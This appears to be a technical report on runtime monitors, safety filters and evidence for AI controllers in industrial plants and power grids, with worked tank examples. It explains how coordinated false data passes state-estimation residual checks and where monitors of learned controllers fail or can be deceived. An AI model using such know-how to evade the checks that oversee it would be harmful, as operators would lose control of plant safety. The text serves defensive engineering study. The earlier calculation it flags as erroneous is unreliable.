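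The worked example also contains mistakes. Two formulas that should both be exact give 0.857 and 0.826 for the same agent. The conditional probabilities in the first calculation, 0.94 and 0.96, do not match the joint failure rates in the second, which imply about 0.916 and 0.949.

A third formula is presented as a lower bound but is an upper bound, because it adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together without subtracting the chance of all three failing together. It gives 0.830, above the exact 0.826 for the same failure rates. If all three layers failed on the same 5% of tasks, it would give 1 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 100% safety, when the true figure is 95%.

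The simplest bound adds the failure probabilities, and it holds however the failures are related. The agent is safe at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 77% of the time.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods cannot yet estimate the inputs, because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps and several layers may rely on the same language model.

Counting whole tasks as trials, as with the tank's fills, would remove some of the dependence, but engineers could then measure the complete agent's safety directly. About 3,000 representative tasks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. To reach the same bound by adding the failure probabilities of three equal layers, engineers would have to show that each layer fails in fewer than 1 in 3,000 tasks, which takes about 9,000 failure-free trials per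 layer.

Splitting the agent into layers therefore saves testing only if some layers have stronger evidence than trials can provide. The functional layer can have a proof like the one for the tank's monitor. The user layer has nothing comparable, because engineers would first have to express people's intentions and the plant's policies in a form a program can check, which Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem.

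## What measurements reveal about the plant and the AI

The tank's monitor and its contract both fail when the gauge sticks at 9 m, because the gauge is their only source of information about the level. Extra instruments help only if they measure the right things. Control engineers can check this with a precise test on a mathematical model of the plant.

### Observability in control theory

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a system observable if its inputs and outputs over a period of time determine its initial state uniquely. Engineers can then calculate every later state from the model. A linear system with n state variables has the form

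x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), y(k) = Cx(k),

where x is the state, u the input and y the measurements at step k. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what the sensors measure. To test the system, engineers stack C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CAⁿ⁻¹, into one matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent.

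Suppose the tank has two unknowns, the level and the amount it rises in each 10-second step. Each step adds the rise to the level and leaves the rise unchanged, so the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| Only sensor | C | CA | Rank | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Flow meter | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | No |

Two gauge readings are enough to find both unknowns. The flow meter reveals the rise but never the level, however long it runs.

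Some faults stay hidden even with both instruments. If the gauge always reads 0.5 m too low, its readings still rise at the right speed and agree with the flow meter. The unknowns are now the level and the gauge's error, and both C and CA are (1, 1), so the rank is 1. A float switch at a known height would expose the error.

The timing of measurements also matters. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of measuring an oscillating particle's position exactly once every half-period. Each reading is the previous one with the opposite sign, so the readings contain no information about the particle's velocity.

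The rank test also ignores measurement error. Two readings taken 10 seconds apart, each wrong by up to 0.05 m, can make an idle tank appear to fill at twice its maximum rate. If the readings are ten minutes apart, the same errors produce an apparent fill rate of at most one-thirtieth of the maximum. Even if a plant is observable, estimating its state accurately may therefore take longer than the controller can wait before acting.

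### Observability in software

Software engineers use the word "observability" more loosely. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project for collecting data about running programs, describes it as the ability to ask questions about a system without knowing its inner workings. Programmers add code that produces logs, metrics and traces. For the tank, a log entry might record one command to the valve, a metric might give the average filling time, and a trace might follow a gauge reading through each program until it results in a valve command.

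Engineers cannot apply the rank test to a large program because no small set of equations describes it, so they have to decide in advance what they may later want to know. Even complete records of the software do not make the plant observable. If the gauge sticks, the logs, metrics and traces will all contain the same wrong level.

### Checking the gauge against the flow meter

With the outlet closed and an inflow of 0.3 cubic metres per second, the level should rise by 0.3 / 100 = 0.003 m, or 3 mm, a second. Each gauge reading may be wrong by 0.05 m, so the change between two readings may be wrong by 0.10 m. After 0.10 / 0.003 = 33 seconds, even a working gauge with the worst possible errors must show some rise. If it shows none, either the gauge is stuck or the flow meter is wrong. In general, the check raises an alarm when

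|change in gauge reading − volume added / 100| > 0.10 m.

This takes 20 seconds at full inflow and more than five minutes at 0.03 cubic metres per second. When nothing is flowing in, a stuck gauge looks the same as a working one.

The monitor's threshold has to allow for the 0.10 m that the level rises before the check can detect a fault. Suppose the gauge sticks at a reading just below the 11.75 m threshold during a fill at full inflow, when the true level is 11.80 m. With one check every 10 seconds, the mismatch first exceeds 0.10 m at the third check, when the level is 11.95 m. The level rises another 0.15 m while the valve closes, so the tank overflows. Lowering the threshold to 11.65 m prevents this but reduces usable capacity by 10 cubic metres.

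On the town's tank, the check also needs a meter on the outlet, because the level can stay steady when as much water leaves as enters. Slow faults are harder to find. Over an hour at 0.3 cubic metres per second, a 2% error in the flow meter adds up to an error of 0.22 m in the calculated level, which could hide a gauge that drifts by the same amount. Both readings can also be wrong at once. If both instruments send their data through one network device and it freezes while the tank is idle, it will keep reporting a level of 9 m and no inflow. The check will still pass during the next fill because those values are consistent.

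### State estimation in a power grid

Grid operators use the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They need to know the voltage at every node of the network, including its phase angle, but their meters mostly measure power flows and contain errors. State estimation finds the voltages that best fit all the readings. In the simplified linear version, the readings z depend on the state x through

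z = Hx + e,

where H comes from the layout and electrical properties of the lines, and e is the meter error. Weighted least squares chooses the estimate x̂ that minimises

J = Σ ((zᵢ − (Hx̂)ᵢ) / σᵢ)²,

where σᵢ is the typical error of meter i, so accurate meters count for more. The estimate is unique only if the rank of H equals the number of unknowns. Any further measurements are redundant, and they make it possible to detect bad data. The difference z − Hx̂ is called the residual, and the operator's software raises an alarm when J exceeds a threshold chosen for a given false-alarm rate.

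In an invented example, two lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts to a town. Three meters measure the two flows and their total, each with a typical error of 2 megawatts. With one redundant meter and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for J is 6.6. The table leaves out ordinary meter noise.

| Case | Readings | Estimated flows | J | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All meters correct | 60, 40, 100 | 60 and 40 | 0 | No |
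| First meter reads 15 too high | 75, 40, 100 | 70 and 35 | 18.75 | Yes |
| First and total both read 15 too high | 75, 40, 115 | 75 and 40 | 0 | No |

In the second case, all three residuals are the same size, so the operators cannot tell from the alarm which meter is wrong. If they discard one meter, they can still calculate both flows but have no redundancy left to detect another fault.

The third case shows the attack that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved possible for any linear estimator of this kind. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds a = Hc to the readings. The new residual is

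(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as the old one. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones will too. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, changing one chosen state variable usually required control of only 10 meters.

The attack is difficult in practice. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that the attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker must also alter readings from protected substations, and experienced operators may notice odd results. False data based on the linear model may have limited effect on large grids, where the model is less accurate. But the proof also covers accidents, so a shared software fault that changes several readings consistently will pass the test too.

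### Defences against coordinated false data

One defence is to protect some of the meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks on the linear estimator. In the example with two lines, any two protected meters are enough because they determine both flows. Protecting only the total meter is not enough, since an attacker could add 15 to one line's reading and subtract 15 from the other's.

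Utilities can also add phasor measurement units, which measure voltages and currents with GPS time stamps. North America has more than 2,500, according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026). The paper describes an experiment in which false GPS signals shifted a unit's clock by a few microseconds, enough to exceed the permitted phase error. It also warns that parts of a grid may become unobservable even after operators detect an attack.

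Moving target defence changes the electrical properties of the lines, which makes the attacker's copy of H outdated. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) found that random changes cannot guarantee detection and that effective changes can noticeably raise operating costs. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) showed that this defence can never fully protect some network structures. Learned detectors are another option, but *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers can craft inputs to deceive them.

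Attackers can also generate false readings without knowing H, by training a neural network on old readings. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that such readings agree with one another too well, because the network reproduces the predictable pattern and smooths away the random meter errors. An alarm for values of J that are too small as well as too large caught up to 99% of these attacks, compared with at most 5% for the usual test. It would not detect the 2009 attack, which keeps the real meter noise and so leaves J unchanged. The paper did not test attackers who adapt to the new alarm, for example by adding noise.

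### Monitoring the AI component

Engineers can monitor the AI's inputs and outputs as well as the plant. Input drift is a gradual change in the data that a model receives, and CISA warns that altering a production process can cause such drift and make the model less accurate. To measure drift on the tank, engineers can calculate the share of fills that started below each level, both in the training data and in recent operation, and take the largest gap between the two shares. With 50 recent fills and a much larger training set, a gap above 0.19 occurs only about 5% of the time if nothing has changed. The test misses changes that don't affect the inputs. For example, if the inlet valve wears and closes more slowly, fills may still start at the usual levels, but the AI has to begin closing the valve earlier than it did in training.

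A test for unfamiliar inputs examines one input at a time. A common measure is the distance d between an input x and the average μ of the training data,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where the matrix S describes how the inputs vary together. An inflow of 0.3 is ordinary and so is a steady level, but with the outlet closed the two should not occur together, so the distance is large. The test misses false inputs that look familiar, such as those from the frozen network device, and familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

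A model's output can also include an estimate of its uncertainty. Flehmig and colleagues estimate the size of a leak with several networks trained from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among the estimates as a warning. This method misses errors that all the networks learned from the same data. Their system also fixes its estimate of the leak rate after 10 seconds and assumes that the rate stays constant. If the leak then grows, the forecast may be too low without its confidence bounds widening.

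Comparing the AI's forecast with that of a physical model can catch some of these errors. If the level is 9 m and the inflow is 0.3 cubic metres per second, a volume calculation predicts 10.8 m after ten minutes. An AI forecast of 10.2 m would be suspicious. The comparison does not show which prediction is wrong, and it misses any error they share, such as an incorrect starting level.

All these signals are indirect. Bloomfield and Rushby note that detecting errors during operation depends on well-defined safety requirements, and that many monitors need AI to perceive their surroundings. The tank has a clear limit at 12.00 m and a gauge to measure its level, but an agent's maintenance advice may have no comparable limit to check against.

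Records of an agent's work are more direct evidence of what it did. For each step, they can include the time, the model version, the prompt, the tool called, the values sent to it and the result. OpenTelemetry is developing a common format for such records in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, made recording prompts optional and required a way to turn it off, partly for privacy. A plant could therefore follow that version and still be unable to tell which instruction led to an action.

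The records also omit anything the agent does outside the recorded tools, such as using a stored password. A record that the agent requested a valve closure does not show that the valve closed, so the same timeline needs to include the valve's measured position. The agent's written explanation is also model output and may not give the real cause of the action.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

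Suppose a detector checks the AI on the tank once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. It detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal checks. A new fault begins in 1 of every 100,000 checks, or about five times a year.

| | Checks per year | Alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| A new fault begins | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Normal operation | 525,595 | 5,256 |

The detector is right 99% of the time, but only about one in a thousand of its alarms signals a real fault, because normal checks are so much more common than faults.

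The detector raises about 14 false alarms a day on one tank. An operator with 20 such tanks would receive about 12 an hour, and spending five minutes on each would take up the whole shift. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Connecting the detector directly to the valve would spare the operator from checking each alarm, but it would stop the inflow about 14 times a day on each tank.

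Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms are independent, three in a row occur about once every two years, while the detector still catches 97% of lasting faults. About nine in ten of the remaining alarms are then real. This requirement adds a delay of two minutes, during which the level can rise by 0.60 m. The improvement will be smaller in practice because an unusual but harmless input often lasts for several minutes and causes several false alarms in a row.

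The check against the flow meter largely avoids this problem because it uses a fixed limit on the gauge's error. It produces no false alarms as long as both instruments stay within their tolerances. Where such a check exists, it is a better basis for automatic action than a statistical detector, whose alarms can prompt a routine inspection instead.

### Measurements that arrive in time

A measurement can prevent an accident only if someone or something can respond before the plant is beyond rescue.

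| Measurement | Earliest sign of a fault on the tank | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input or high uncertainty | Next decision, within 10 seconds | Switch to the fallback controller |
| Gauge compared with flow meter | 30 seconds at full inflow | Close the inlet |
| Input drift | About a week, at seven fills a day | Retest or retrain the AI |
| Record of an agent's actions | When someone reads it | Find the cause and count failures |

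The same measurement may leave enough time to act in one situation but not in another. If an operator takes five minutes to respond, as assumed earlier, they can prevent an overflow when the gauge sticks at 9 m during a fill at full inflow, but not when it sticks at 11 m. At 11 m, the check has to close the valve automatically.

Records can also help prevent failures if the plant uses them before an action takes effect. For example, when an agent requests a change to the trip's settings, the interface can record the request and hold it until an engineer approves it. Someone who first sees the request in a log the next morning can only learn why the trip failed overnight. The plant should keep these records where the agent cannot alter them.

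Records that arrive too late to prevent an accident are still evidence of how often the AI fails, because they include the times an operator or the trip prevented an overfill.

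## Experiments with monitors around learned controllers

A proof about a monitor leaves practical questions open, such as how often the monitor will intervene, how much it will reduce performance and whether the finished software implements the mathematics correctly. Researchers have studied these questions by putting monitors around neural networks, mostly in simulation.

### A neural voltage controller on a microgrid

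Damare and colleagues tested their switching rule in 2022 on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the solar panels' inverter, which converts their output to alternating current, and had to keep the voltage there within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency as power changes. The grid model ran on RTDS, a real-time simulator standard in the power industry, with a new decision every 3.2 milliseconds. The table gives the average time each controller took to bring the voltage close to its target.

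| Configuration | Neural network | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Solar only, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms |
| Solar and diesel, on their own | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms |
| Solar, diesel and battery, on their own | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms |

The network was about 30% faster in every configuration. The monitor never intervened in the 100 runs of each configuration, so it did not reduce performance and raised no false alarms. For the same reason, the runs are weak evidence that it would prevent a violation.

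To test the monitor, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The fallback took over after 127.4 steps on average. Without the monitor, the voltage passed its limit after 130.2 steps, so the switch came about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the violation would have occurred. The monitor therefore left little of the permitted range unused, at least against a steady and predictable error.

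They also attacked the neural network by searching 100,000 starting states for ones from which it would give an unsafe command. They found 8, 6 and 5 such states in the three configurations. All 19 led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor. Even if these states were a random sample, 19 successes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 15%. The theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the attack test, which mainly checks that the software implements the theorem correctly. The attack did not target the measurements the monitor relied on.

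The researchers then retrained the network on the cases that had triggered the fallback. When the fallback kept control for longer, and so produced more training data, the retrained network no longer failed from any of the 19 states. But those were the states used for retraining, and a new search might have found others from which it failed.

The network ran on an off-campus computer with a round trip of 4.34 milliseconds, so every command arrived one control period late. The decision module ran inside the simulator and did not depend on that link. If a plant put its monitor at the far end of such a link, the delay would use up part of a margin of only three periods.

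### An aircraft that steers by camera

The microgrid's monitor could rely on a good voltage measurement. A vision system is harder to monitor because the neural network itself estimates the quantity that matters, such as an aircraft's position on a runway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors around a network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and guide its steering.

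| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Tracks the distance from the centreline using GPS velocity | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Tracks the distance using measured accelerations | When the other two are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To allow recovery after an intervention |

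A selector chose the most trustworthy position estimate, and a second component commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft avoids some unnecessary stops on a runway. The same approach would suit the town's water tank.

The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, the US military research programme that helped fund it. Cofer deliberately used badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 4 p.m., and another had learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These individual demonstrations show that the design can work, but Cofer gives no failure rates, such as how often the aircraft left the runway with and without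 monitors.

The three position monitors are not fully independent, even though they use different sensors. The computer vision monitor corrects the GPS monitor's position, and either one can supply the inertial monitor's starting point. If the vision software mistook another painted line for the centreline, the error could spread to all three monitors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Cofer used the confidence monitor only to help restore normal operation and relied on the position monitors to detect danger. This division is sensible because the familiarity of an input doesn't determine whether the output is correct.

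Suppose 100 of every 1,000 fills of the tank begin in conditions missing from the AI's training data. The AI makes a dangerous error on 5 of these and on 15 of the 900 familiar fills. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 100 but catch only 5 of the 20 errors, and 95 of its alarms would be unnecessary. A detector that flagged 50 fills and caught 15 errors would be much more useful, even though it would miss at least half of the unfamiliar fills.

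*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) reports experiments on standard image datasets in which excellent scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety. The scores also did not identify which detector was best at catching the model's errors. A plant should therefore test a detector on data that includes familiar inputs the AI gets wrong, and score it by the share of dangerous errors it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

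### Recent comparisons on power grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a learned controller that can switch lines and change generator output. Before each action, a runtime monitor simulates one step ahead. If any line would carry more than its limit, the monitor replaces the proposed action with the closest one from a short list of safer actions.

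In 30 simulated runs of up to 200 steps on a small grid, the controller kept the grid running for 164.3 steps on average without the monitor and 187.6 with it. Average peak line loading fell from 92% to 89% of the limit. Reward per step rose by about 16%, so the monitor did not reduce performance by this measure. Malik gives the averages without their spread, which makes it hard to judge how much of the difference was due to chance.

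After a forced line outage, the learned controller alone failed within 50 steps on average. Adding a monitor helped, but it had to intervene often. A two-level controller, in which the learned part set broad goals and a monitored lower level carried them out, survived all 200 steps with few interventions. This supports the view that a monitor works better around a controller that seldom needs correction.

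The results do not support Malik's claim that safety in this design is independent of the quality of the learned controller. With the monitor, the learned controller averaged 187.6 steps, so some runs ended early. A baseline labelled "Random Safe", which appears to combine random actions with the same monitor, lasted 102.1 steps, fewer than the learned controller without a monitor.

This is probably because the monitor checks only whether the grid will be within its limits after one step, not whether it can be kept there afterwards. On the tank, such a check would allow another ten seconds of full inflow at 11.85 m, the highest level at which closing the valve still prevents an overflow.

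Monitors have also improved voltage control. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) compared learned controllers for small energy sources with and without a layer that corrects unsafe commands. The controller with this layer avoided the penalties for voltage violations that the others incurred. One of the others never fully eliminated small violations.

Test conditions can hide such differences. In the power benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026), which includes no monitor, every method had zero or almost zero voltage violations under familiar conditions, even when nothing controlled the devices. A monitor tested under those conditions would have had almost nothing to prevent. With a narrower permitted voltage range, violations occurred in 8.73 steps per run without control, 5.97 with a conventional droop controller and 4.91 with the best learned controllers.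 A learned controller trained with an explicit penalty for violations did worse than the droop controller, at 7.94.

### A learned monitor in a telephone network

A mobile base station can divide its radio capacity into slices, each serving one kind of traffic. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) uses a learned controller to choose each slice's share and a safety layer to check each choice. The layer predicts the resulting delay for users. If the predicted delay exceeds the limit, the layer substitutes the closest allocation whose predicted delay is within it.

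In simulations that included real traffic from virtual reality games, the system had up to 93% fewer violations of the delay limit than the controllers it was compared with, and used up to 22% less capacity. These are the best results from several comparisons. The system was also trained with a new reward function that penalised delay, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the safety layer alone.

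Unlike the trusted monitor in Simplex, the safety layer itself contains a learned model, because no formula for the delay was available. Unusual traffic could therefore mislead both the controller and the model that checks it. The published algorithm also doesn't specify what to do when a station is so overloaded that no allocation would meet the limit. A large reduction in violations is valuable for a phone service, where a violation means a delayed picture, but a chemical plant would need a stronger justification for accepting the violations that remain.

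### What a filter costs

Laboratory control problems are much simpler than a plant, but they allow cleaner comparisons than grids. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test of a safety filter on a learned controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller broke the safety limit in 23% of steps without the filter and in none with it, with practically the same performance score (88.5 against 88.6). Penalising violations during training instead of using a filter left the rate at 22% and cut the average score to 54.4. The results come from only three training runs per method.

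A filter with a faulty check gives weaker protection. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on simulated robot tasks. One simulated the fallback's path and had no violations, and the filtered controller performed at least as well as the unfiltered controllers. The other used a learned estimate of safety and greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

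Retraining the AI doesn't invalidate a filter's proof, but the retrained AI may perform badly with the filter in place. In *FAITH* (2026), controllers trained without the filter scored lower on their task because they had not adapted to its corrections. On the tank, if an AI plans its fills for a valve that stays fully open up to 11.75 m, those plans may work poorly when a filter starts closing the valve at 11.35 m.

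The cart experiments also measured how often the filter changed a command, which matters because a filter that overrode every command could avoid violations while making the AI useless. This count includes necessary interventions. To find the unnecessary ones, engineers can rerun each simulation from the same starting point without the filter and check whether the plant stays within its limits. They can't do this with a real tank because they can't exactly reproduce the conditions of an earlier run.

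Evidence from process control is thinner. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested filters on a simulated process with four connected tanks, with 100 trials per setting. The filters received commands from a conventional controller with random noise added. Random noise is a poor substitute for a learned model's mistakes, which tend to persist across many decisions.

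A filter can also disturb the process it protects. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies a filter to the production of antibodies for medicines and adjusts its safety margin as data arrive, to avoid constraint violations without wasting capacity. The paper assumes, without proof, that the filter's corrections will not make the process unstable. A plant would have to test that assumption on its own equipment.

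### Hazards between working parts

A hazard analysis looks for failures that tests comparing a system with and without a monitor may have left out. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers one aircraft into formation behind another. A runtime monitor corrects the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A second monitor hands control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on variables such as speed or angle of attack.

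The method examines every signal between the parts. For each one, analysts ask what would happen if it came in the wrong situation, failed to come, came too early or late, or lasted for the wrong time. Several of the hazards they found can arise even if each part meets its own specification:

- The collision monitor may order a turn that avoids the other aircraft but exceeds the second monitor's limits. The second monitor then disconnects the collision monitor in the middle of the manoeuvre.
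- One part may send a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots. A command for 300 knots would be sent as 506 and read as 506 knots.
- The parts may run on separate clocks and drift apart, so that a correct command arrives too late.
- The crew may switch the collision monitor off and on again when the aircraft is already too close to the other one. The monitor's proof does not cover that starting point.
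- A turn may satisfy both monitors and still take the aircraft through the other's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, which neither monitor checks.

The first hazard resembles the conflict between the tank's monitor and its trip. Hobbs and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which the first monitor makes only corrections that stay within the second monitor's limits. They also require a shared clock, agreed units and a check before anyone switches the monitor back on. They rely on the safety pilot to handle the jet wash, which would work in a plant only if its operators had time to act.

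A formal proof can also uncover some of these problems. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved that one drone could follow another safely, but their proof required a limit on the time between the monitor's checks.

Conflicts become more common when a system has several AI components. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), Belter and Głąbowski review telephone networks in which one controller may add capacity to speed up traffic while another removes capacity to save energy. Each decision can be acceptable alone, but together they can degrade the service. Existing safeguards mostly follow fixed rules, and some undo a change only after performance has fallen. Belter and Głąbowski found no general method for checking such combinations during operation.

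The hazard analysis gives no probabilities, and it covers an aircraft test that had not taken place. It is useful for choosing which cases to test. For the tank, these would include restarting the monitor at 11.90 m and letting the monitor and the trip act at the same time.

### What simulation cannot settle

An experiment can reveal an error in the monitor's model only if the simulator does not contain the same error. Damare and colleagues derived their monitor from equations based partly on the RTDS model, then tested the monitor in RTDS. They compared the equations with RTDS over 100 runs, and in the first configuration the voltages never differed by more than 0.08%. This shows that the equations match the simulator, but not that either matches a real microgrid.

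Each microgrid run also lasted only 10 seconds, so the 300 ordinary runs of the neural network add up to 50 minutes. By the rule for failure-free operation, 50 minutes without a violation supports, with 95% confidence, a violation rate below one per 17 minutes or so. Short runs also leave out slow changes. For instance, the battery never switched between charging and discharging during a run, although the two modes follow different equations.

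Longer simulations would provide more test hours, but researchers would still have to choose which faults to simulate. Cofer chose networks trained at the wrong time of day, and Malik chose line outages. Both are reasonable tests, but engineers can learn little about how often a plant will fail from a success rate on selected faults unless they know how common each fault is and which faults were left out.

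Engineers can reduce these weaknesses by having a separate team build the simulator, by varying parameters such as the tank valve's closing time, and by replaying faults from maintenance records. They can also test the actual monitor hardware with simulated sensor signals, which would expose delays and unit errors that a software-only test might miss.

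## Experiments with language models that propose plant actions

A language model can explain its advice, cite evidence or write a whole control program, so engineers can examine its work before anything in the plant moves. But a model can explain a problem well and still recommend a bad action. Suppose a model advising the tank's operators correctly diagnoses a slow inlet valve and recommends opening it fully to flush out dirt. The level is 11.80 m, and a valve that takes 120 seconds to close adds 0.30 m while it shuts, so the tank would overflow.

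### Checking the action separately from the diagnosis

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap between diagnosis and action. The model receives a plant's state, alarms, notes on which sensors to trust, the relevant procedure and its level of authority. Software turns its reply into an action record, which lists the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the model's confidence and a fallback. The record then goes through seven checks.

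| Check | Question | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| T0, record | Is the record complete, and does it match the plant? | The advice names a valve that doesn't exist |
| T1, evidence | Is the evidence valid and current? | It relies on a gauge already marked as faulty |
| T2, hazard | Does the advice address the danger that matters? | It ignores the risk of overflow |
| T3, admissibility | Do the procedure and the model's authority allow the action? | It orders a valve change when the model may only advise |
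| T4, consequences | Does a rule or simulation predict an acceptable result? | It opens a slow valve fully at 11.80 m |
| T5, usefulness | Which of the acceptable actions is best? | A needlessly slow fill ranks lower |
| T6, audit | Can a reviewer reconstruct the decision? | The report shows which source each check used |

Advice that fails any check from T0 to T4 gets no score, so a clear explanation can't make up for a predicted overflow. Advice that passes every check gets a score weighted 30% on consequences, 20% each on admissibility and usefulness, and 15% each on evidence and hazard. Fixed rules and simulations determine the results, not a second language model acting as judge. The plant profile, a file of limits and procedures written by engineers, also sets how far ahead T4 must check, so a model can't pass by choosing a period that ends just before the overflow.

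The model's authority has three levels: advising, proposing limited corrections for a person to approve, and proposing actions within a fixed operating range. Degraded evidence can reduce this authority, but the model cannot extend it by claiming urgency. Advice to wait, verify or call someone can pass every check. In one distillation-column case, the model lacks the authority to act, so the only acceptable response is to escalate the decision.

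The August 2026 release contains no results from any model, so it gives no figure for the share of advice that each check rejects. Misra and colleagues list tests of commercial and open models as a next step. The release covers two processes, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column, and both profiles come from the same project. All the cases are public, so a developer could tune a model to them.

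ADMITBench evaluates advice offline, so Misra and colleagues do not call it a protection layer. It cannot switch a plant to a fallback controller, lacks the formal guarantees of a verified runtime monitor, and does not replace layers of protection analysis. A pass means only that one record met the rules in one plant profile. If the profile still gives the valve's closing time as 60 seconds when the valve now takes longer, advice that is safe only with the 60-second closing time will pass.

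### Well-formed answers and correct answers

Constrained decoding, which blocks any word that would break a schema, can guarantee an answer's form. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured form and correctness separately in three small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Compared with only asking for JSON, a common format for structured data, enforcing a schema raised the share of well-formed answers from 61.5% to 100%. The share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, although it rose in one of the three models. Well-formed but wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total.

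The loss looks smaller if we count only correct answers that are usable by software. Without enforcement, many correct answers came in a form the software couldn't read, so only 12.0% of answers were correct and usable, compared with 11.0% with enforcement.

A test on calendar entries gave a clearer result, because one of these models produced well-formed entries every time in both modes. Its share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under enforcement. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the meeting's length was wrong, for example 180 minutes instead of 30. A plant interface could accept the same mistake in a pump's running time.

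Results vary among larger models. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard mathematics problems and asked for free reasoning, prose that covered a list of required points, or JSON with the same points. The prose version separates the effect of the JSON format from that of longer instructions.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
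| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that were cut off when they ran out of space, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with ample space. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only seven answers in 133.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found instead, in *The Format Tax*, that Haiku 4.5 did about one point better on mathematics when asked for JSON. Fan's schema probably explains much of the difference, because its required fields for the known values, the approach, every step and its verification used up the space. Two other recent commercial models also lost no accuracy on average from a format request alone. The six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute an average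 loss of 3.9 points to the request for a format and 1.6 to its enforcement.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing JSON output harmed accuracy more than asking for it did. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The main argument against blaming enforcement comes from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. Let P be the probability that a model writes the correct answer, and let Z₁ be the share of its probability that falls on permitted words at the first step, Z₂ at the second, and so on. Blocking the other words scales up the permitted ones, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

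P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P,

because no Z exceeds 1. In tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons had mostly measured differences in prompts and formats.

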